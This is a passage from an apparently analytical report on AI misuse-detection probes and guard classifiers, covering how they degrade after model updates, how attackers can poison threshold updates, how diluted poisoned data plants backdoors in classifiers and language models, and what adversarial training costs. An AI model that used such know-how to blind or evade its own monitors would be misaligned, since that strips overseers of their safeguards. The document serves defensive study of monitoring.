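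This dependence on one model is a disadvantage that guard models don't share. Alfano and colleagues note that their cyber probe works for a specific model and a fixed policy, and that transfer to other deployed systems is still an open question.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, then changed the models and tested the same probes again. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43%, and fine-tuning a quantized model in 54%.

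The changed models usually still contained the information, and new probes trained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, learns a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gives the mapped activations to the old probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case counted as repaired if its AUROC regained half the loss or rose above 0.70.

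Developers may need to change the probe substantially if they use it to train the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) finds that training a model against a fixed probe shifts the model's activations so that the probe no longer works. When the researchers kept updating the probe, its weights rotated by up to about 90 degrees, so the final direction had almost nothing in common with the first.

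### Thresholds that shift

After a model update, a probe may still rank exchanges well even though its threshold is now wrong. If the update lowers every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but fewer harmful exchanges exceed the threshold.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports 18 tests with public language models. Shire and Kim set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

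In one test, the probe's miss rate instead more than doubled. When Mistral-7B-Instruct changed from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, but AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator who monitored only AUROC or complaints about false alarms would not have noticed the problem.

The remedy is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and choose a new threshold. In the nine tests for which Shire and Kim report this repair, it brought the average false-positive rate back to within 4% of its target without new labels. Duan's mapping method restored the rate less reliably. With one way of fitting the map, the false-positive rate remained off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases tested, even though the estimator ranked prompts well.

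Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the miss rate. The operator also needs stored harmful prompts, including disguised ones, to check for misses.

### Poisoned updates

If an operator updates the estimator using live traffic, attackers can try to influence what it learns, and a small amount of bad data can be enough. Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 stored harmless prompts with harmful prompts that scored very high. The threshold was meant to flag at most 1% of the stored prompts, and the ten harmful ones made up that entire 1%. The new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

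Poisoned training examples can be hard to recognize. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) shows that examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor when a developer mixes them with clean data. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger.

One of their experiments used a small classifier of handwritten digits. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. They trained the classifier on these and some correctly labeled images of other digits, then tested it on new images of those other digits with the patch. It called 9.8% of them a 7. When the researchers added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, this rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, it was at most 0.3%.

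Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples help the classifier learn what the trigger means. In the poisoned data, the trigger always appears together with a certain kind of task, so training can attribute the behavior to either one. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule out the task. Their simple model of the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 ÷ [1 + c ÷ n_p + c ÷ (a + q × n_c)]

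where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples. In a matching experiment with the language model Qwen3-8B, the backdoor's success rate rose from 0% to 72%.

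An estimator's update data could have the same structure, with a few examples from an untrusted source among many clean ones of the same kind. If so, the suspicious batch could look harmless when a test version is trained on it alone. Clarke and colleagues did not test safety classifiers, but their result is a good reason to test the estimator after training it on the full mixture. They also suggest removing features that show where examples came from, such as unusual templates, but have not tested this.

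Another defense is human confirmation, which Ming and colleagues require before each round to keep bad examples out of the training data. Retraining from the base model also makes recovery easier, because the developer can remove a bad batch and train again without keeping any of its effects.

A private set of labeled harmful prompts can help find damage that other checks don't detect. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls an update to the language model and tries to hide one category of harm from the probe. The attack worked for one of three categories, in three of five attempts, without triggering checks of AUROC or the estimated false-positive rate. A check on separate harmful prompts from each category detected all three successful attempts. The researchers designed this check after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to get around it.

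### Avoiding the first costly mistake

Even a perfect update cannot prevent the miss that prompted it. This is acceptable under the standard goal in online learning, which is a low average number of mistakes. But a low average is not enough if one mistake can be catastrophic. A system that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds.

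Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. Let μₜ be the probability that the learner avoids catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. Its regret after T rounds is

(the mentor's μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T) − (the learner's μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T)

The goal is for this difference to approach zero while the learner asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, a learner either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty.

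The goal is achievable under two further assumptions. The first is that the mentor's behavior follows a rule from a class that is learnable in the standard setting without catastrophes. The second, local generalization, is that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for similar inputs. Formally, for any inputs x and x′, replacing the mentor's action for x with its action for x′ changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe on x by at most L × (the distance between x and x′), for some constant L.

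For a risk estimator, asking for help means holding back an exchange until a reviewer or a stronger classifier has judged it. Random audits after the fact do not count, because the user already has the answer. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so harm the reviewer would miss remains a problem.

Local generalization is the harder assumption to defend for misuse. An attacker and a defender may make dual-use requests that produce nearly identical activations but need opposite decisions. The estimator then can't safely infer the right decision for one request from the other, so it needs feedback on both.

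## What adversarial training and continual updating cost

To reduce misses, a developer has to find and label attacks, train the estimator, update it as attacks and models change, and run it on live traffic. Fitting a small probe takes very little computation. The larger costs are people's time and the computation needed to run the language model that the probe reads.

### Finding attacks

Attackers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's cascade with a probe. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, that time would cost about $174,000, before any bounties. This was a testing cost, because the attackers were working on a finished system. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the hours from server logs, so the figure probably leaves out time the attackers spent thinking offline.

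Successful attacks take more attempts to find as the estimator improves. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, each success takes 1 ÷ p attempts on average, so halving p doubles the number of attempts needed for each new training example. People also need more time to find them. Four attacks on Anthropic's oldest system got answers to all eight test questions, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on each attack. Only one attack did the same against the classifier that reads the whole exchange, and it took 100 hours.

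Automated search costs less per attack, but a more elaborate search does not always work better. Kramár and colleagues gave an attacking model up to ten turns to revise each attack using feedback, but making the same number of independent first attempts worked better. Improving the attacker's instructions with AlphaEvolve raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%, which reduced the number of attempts per success from 5 to about 3.8.

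Attacks on AI agents also need an environment for the agent to work in. Reflection AI used both real software environments and simulated ones, in which a language model generates the tools' responses. Simulated environments cost less to build, and training on them worked nearly as well. On conversations from real environments, a probe trained on simulated data scored 0.892, compared with 0.903 for one trained on real data.

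### Labeling

Reflection AI's training set contains 1,041,072 labeled chunks from about 52,000 conversations, and the validation and test sets contain another 243,000. Labeling each chunk took several calls to a language model, at a price Alfano and colleagues do not report. If we assume, purely for illustration, an average of five calls per chunk and half a cent per call, labeling all the chunks would cost about $32,000. A person who spent one minute on each chunk would need about 21,000 hours.

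More labels do not help every probe. Cunningham and colleagues trained their linear probe on about a quarter of the available exchanges, because using more did not improve it. Reflection AI's recurrent probe was still improving at a million training chunks. A linear probe can represent only simple rules, which may be why it stopped benefiting from more data sooner.

Kramár and colleagues used far fewer examples, 3,175 in all. Security experts selected and labeled the 1,928 short attacks among them, so each label probably cost much more than one from a language model.

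### Why K search steps cost about K + 1 passes

Before each weight update, a gradient-based attack search calculates which small change to the example would raise the loss most, makes that change and repeats this K times. Each step takes a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. The weight update then takes one more forward and backward pass on the altered example. An ordinary update needs only that last pair, so

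cost of an adversarial update ≈ (K + 1) × cost of an ordinary update

With ten search steps, each update takes about 11 times as much compute as one without the search, if every step computes all the gradients. But a search step can skip the gradients for the weights, which by a common rule of thumb saves about a third of its work and lowers the factor to about 7.7.

How much this matters depends on the size of the model the search has to run. The estimates below are for Reflection AI's probe, which takes about 688,000 operations per token, and for Beam, which uses about 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token. They assume that a forward pass through Beam takes two operations per parameter and that a full training pass takes three times as many operations as a forward pass.

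| Task | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary probe update on stored activations | 2.1 million |
| Probe update with ten search steps on stored activations | 23 million |
| Running ten reworded prompts through Beam | 460 billion |
| Ordinary update of Beam itself | 138 billion |
| Update of Beam with ten search steps | 1.5 trillion |

With stored activations, the search multiplies a very small amount of compute. A search over wordings takes a lot of compute even if the developer trains only the probe, because Beam has to process each new wording before the probe can score it. Beam can stop at the middle layer that the probe reads, which might halve the compute. Training Beam itself against a gradient-based search takes the most compute of any option in the table.

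Alfano and colleagues trained the probe for four passes over 2.1 billion tokens, which takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations. Running those tokens through Beam once to get the activations takes about 10²⁰, or some 5,600 times as many. Even with ten search steps per update, fitting the probe would take about 0.2% as much computation as that single run of Beam. These are estimates, as the researchers do not report their GPU-hours.

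The low-compute search may produce activations that no real prompt can cause, so a developer who wants realistic disguises has to spend the compute to run the language model.

### Storing activations, and the cost of long prompts

Activations take up a lot of space. Reflection AI's probe reads 5,120 numbers per token, or about 10 kilobytes at two bytes each, so the activations for its training set would fill about 22 terabytes. A probe that reads all 46 layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377 kilobytes per token, so the same number of tokens would fill about 800 terabytes.

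Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk, which lets them test new probe designs quickly. Cunningham and colleagues instead recommend recomputing activations during training, because moving the saved data took longer than running the model again. They can also train several probes at once on each fresh batch. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of layers each team's probes read, since their own read only one.

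Even with one layer, a million-token prompt takes 10 gigabytes at 10 kilobytes per token. Kramár and colleagues could not fit all their long prompts into their processors' memory at once, so their software had to keep moving data in and out. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

A better probe design avoided most of the 22-fold cost of training on long prompts. That training nearly eliminated the attention probe's misses on long attacks. The probe the researchers selected achieved about 98% of that reduction after training only on short prompts. Its error across all the tests, as weighted by the researchers, was 2.64%, compared with 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long prompts and 3.53% for the same probe trained without them.

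Searching for a better design also takes computation. AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs. If every trial had included training on long prompts, the search would have required as much computation as 55,000 trials on short ones.

### Repeated updating

Sangfor's system takes about 16 hours to teach its guard model a new threat. People spend about 2 of those hours confirming the threat and preparing examples. Generating about 4,000 training examples takes 5 hours, checking and selecting them takes 3, and training takes 6 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 48 GPU-hours. Two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues studied needed an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which added about 8 hours. The manual process that the system replaced took 40 to 90 hours per threat. These figures exclude the price of the outside language models that write the examples.

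Each round trains a new model on all the examples kept so far, so each round takes more computation than the last. The system slows this growth by keeping only 50% to 70% of each batch. For the gambling threat, training on 2,740 of the 4,000 new examples gave an F1 of 98.6, compared with 97.3 for the full batch. Keeping only the 2,080 examples that the old model classified wrongly or with low confidence lowered F1 to 90.1, so some of the easy examples are still worth the extra computation.

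Each AdaptiveGuard update takes 0.6 seconds and 1.3 gigabytes of memory, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard needs 2.04 seconds and 27.1 gigabytes. AdaptiveGuard needs a median of two updates to learn a new kind of jailbreak, or about 1.2 seconds of training.

These times do not include labeling, because Yang and colleagues already knew that every update prompt was unsafe. Reviewers would need about 2,900 hours to check the 350,000 triggers estimated earlier for ordinary prompts if each took 30 seconds, a figure chosen only for illustration.

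The computation needed to update a probe depends mainly on whether the language model has changed. If it has not, the developer only needs activations for the new examples. If it has, retraining the probe on all the old examples means running them through the new model. For Reflection AI's training set, that would take roughly another 10²⁰ operations, as many as Beam uses to read about 52,000 long conversations.

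### Running the estimator

An operator trains the estimator occasionally but runs it on every exchange. By the estimates given at the start, a small guard model takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times a linear probe's 377,000.

Some probe designs need much more compute than others. Alfano and colleagues tested one with global attention, which compares each token with all earlier ones, so the computation per token grows as the conversation gets longer. In a conversation of 200,000 tokens, it averages about 103 million operations per token, 150 times as many as the recurrent probe. It was also slightly worse at finding harmful chunks, scoring 0.871 to the recurrent probe's 0.884.

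In a cascade, nearly all the running cost comes from the text classifiers. The table compares Anthropic's systems.

| System | Computation relative to the oldest system | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as first stage | 3.5% | 0.050% |

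The percentages in the middle column are relative to the oldest system's overhead, not to the compute used to run Claude. The original 2025 version of that system increased compute use by 23%. If the version in the table had about the same overhead, the newest system would add about 0.8%.

The drop from 150% to 27.8% is a factor of 5.4, and the two-stage design accounts for only part of it. A newer, more efficient second-stage classifier gave a factor of 3 on its own. The probe accounts for the further drop to 3.5%. In the text cascade, the first stage used about 77% of the computation and passed on about 10% of the traffic. Replacing it with a probe removes almost all of that 77%, and the probe passes on only 5.5% of the traffic, which leaves 27.8% × 0.23 × 0.55 = 3.5%.

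Using a more expensive classifier more often can increase errors. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified only the cases where the probe was uncertain. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the running cost. The error was lowest when Flash classified about 8% of cases and rose when it classified more, although the uncertainty in these results is large.

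A probe can slow a service much more than you would expect from counting its operations. Reflection AI's probe adds only about 0.0015% to Beam's arithmetic. But Alfano and colleagues found that when the probe shared one of the four GPUs running Beam, output throughput fell by 4.8% with 64 concurrent users. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, partly because the system holds back each token until its risk score arrives.

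Giving the probe a fifth GPU reduced the throughput loss to 0.6%. But it adds 25% more hardware, so throughput per GPU falls by about 20%, compared with 4.8% when the probe shares a GPU. The extra GPU also shortened the median time for a complete response from 3.72 to 3.50 seconds, compared with 3.16 seconds without a probe. Sharing a GPU is therefore better unless response time matters more than hardware cost.

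### The cost of each miss avoided

To decide whether another round of adversarial training is worthwhile, a developer can calculate

cost per miss avoided = (cost of the round + extra false alarms × cost of each) ÷ misses avoided

In the next table, the earlier service's 10 million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, are one month's traffic. The other numbers are invented. The estimator starts with a miss rate of 20%, each false alarm costs $5, and the benefit of each round lasts one month. Later rounds cost more because attacks are harder to find.

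| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate before and after | 20% → 10% | 10% → 6% | 6% → 5% |
| Misses avoided | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Extra false alarms | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost of the round | $20,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of the extra false alarms | $5,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost per miss avoided | $250 | $1,000 | $6,000 |

If the operator values avoiding a miss at $1,500, the first two rounds are worthwhile and the third is not. The average cost over all three rounds is $833 per miss avoided, so a developer who looked only at the average would wrongly approve the third. Even if the third round's training were free, its false alarms would cost $2,000 per miss avoided.

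The developer should also compare each round with lowering the threshold. In the earlier comparison of the two settings of Reflection AI's probe, the looser one caused about 420 more false alarms on ordinary coding traffic for each miss it avoided. At $5 per false alarm, each avoided miss costs about $2,100, which is more than in the second round of training and less than in the third.

The cost per miss avoided depends heavily on how long the improvement lasts. If attackers found a way around each round within a week, the first round would cost about $850 per miss avoided and the second $3,250. If the improvement lasted a year, the cost of training would be spread over more avoided misses, but the false alarms would continue every month.

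The cost per harmful answer prevented is higher than the cost per miss, because the model refuses some of the requests that the estimator misses. If it answered 73% of them, as in Karne's test, the first round would cost about $340 per harmful answer prevented, compared with $250 per miss.

Small improvements are also expensive to verify. To distinguish a 6% miss rate from a 5% one with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 4,000 labeled harmful exchanges for each version of the estimator, or fewer if both versions are tested on the same exchanges. The cost of the third round in the example would have to include such a test. Without it, the developer might not know whether the round had reduced misses.
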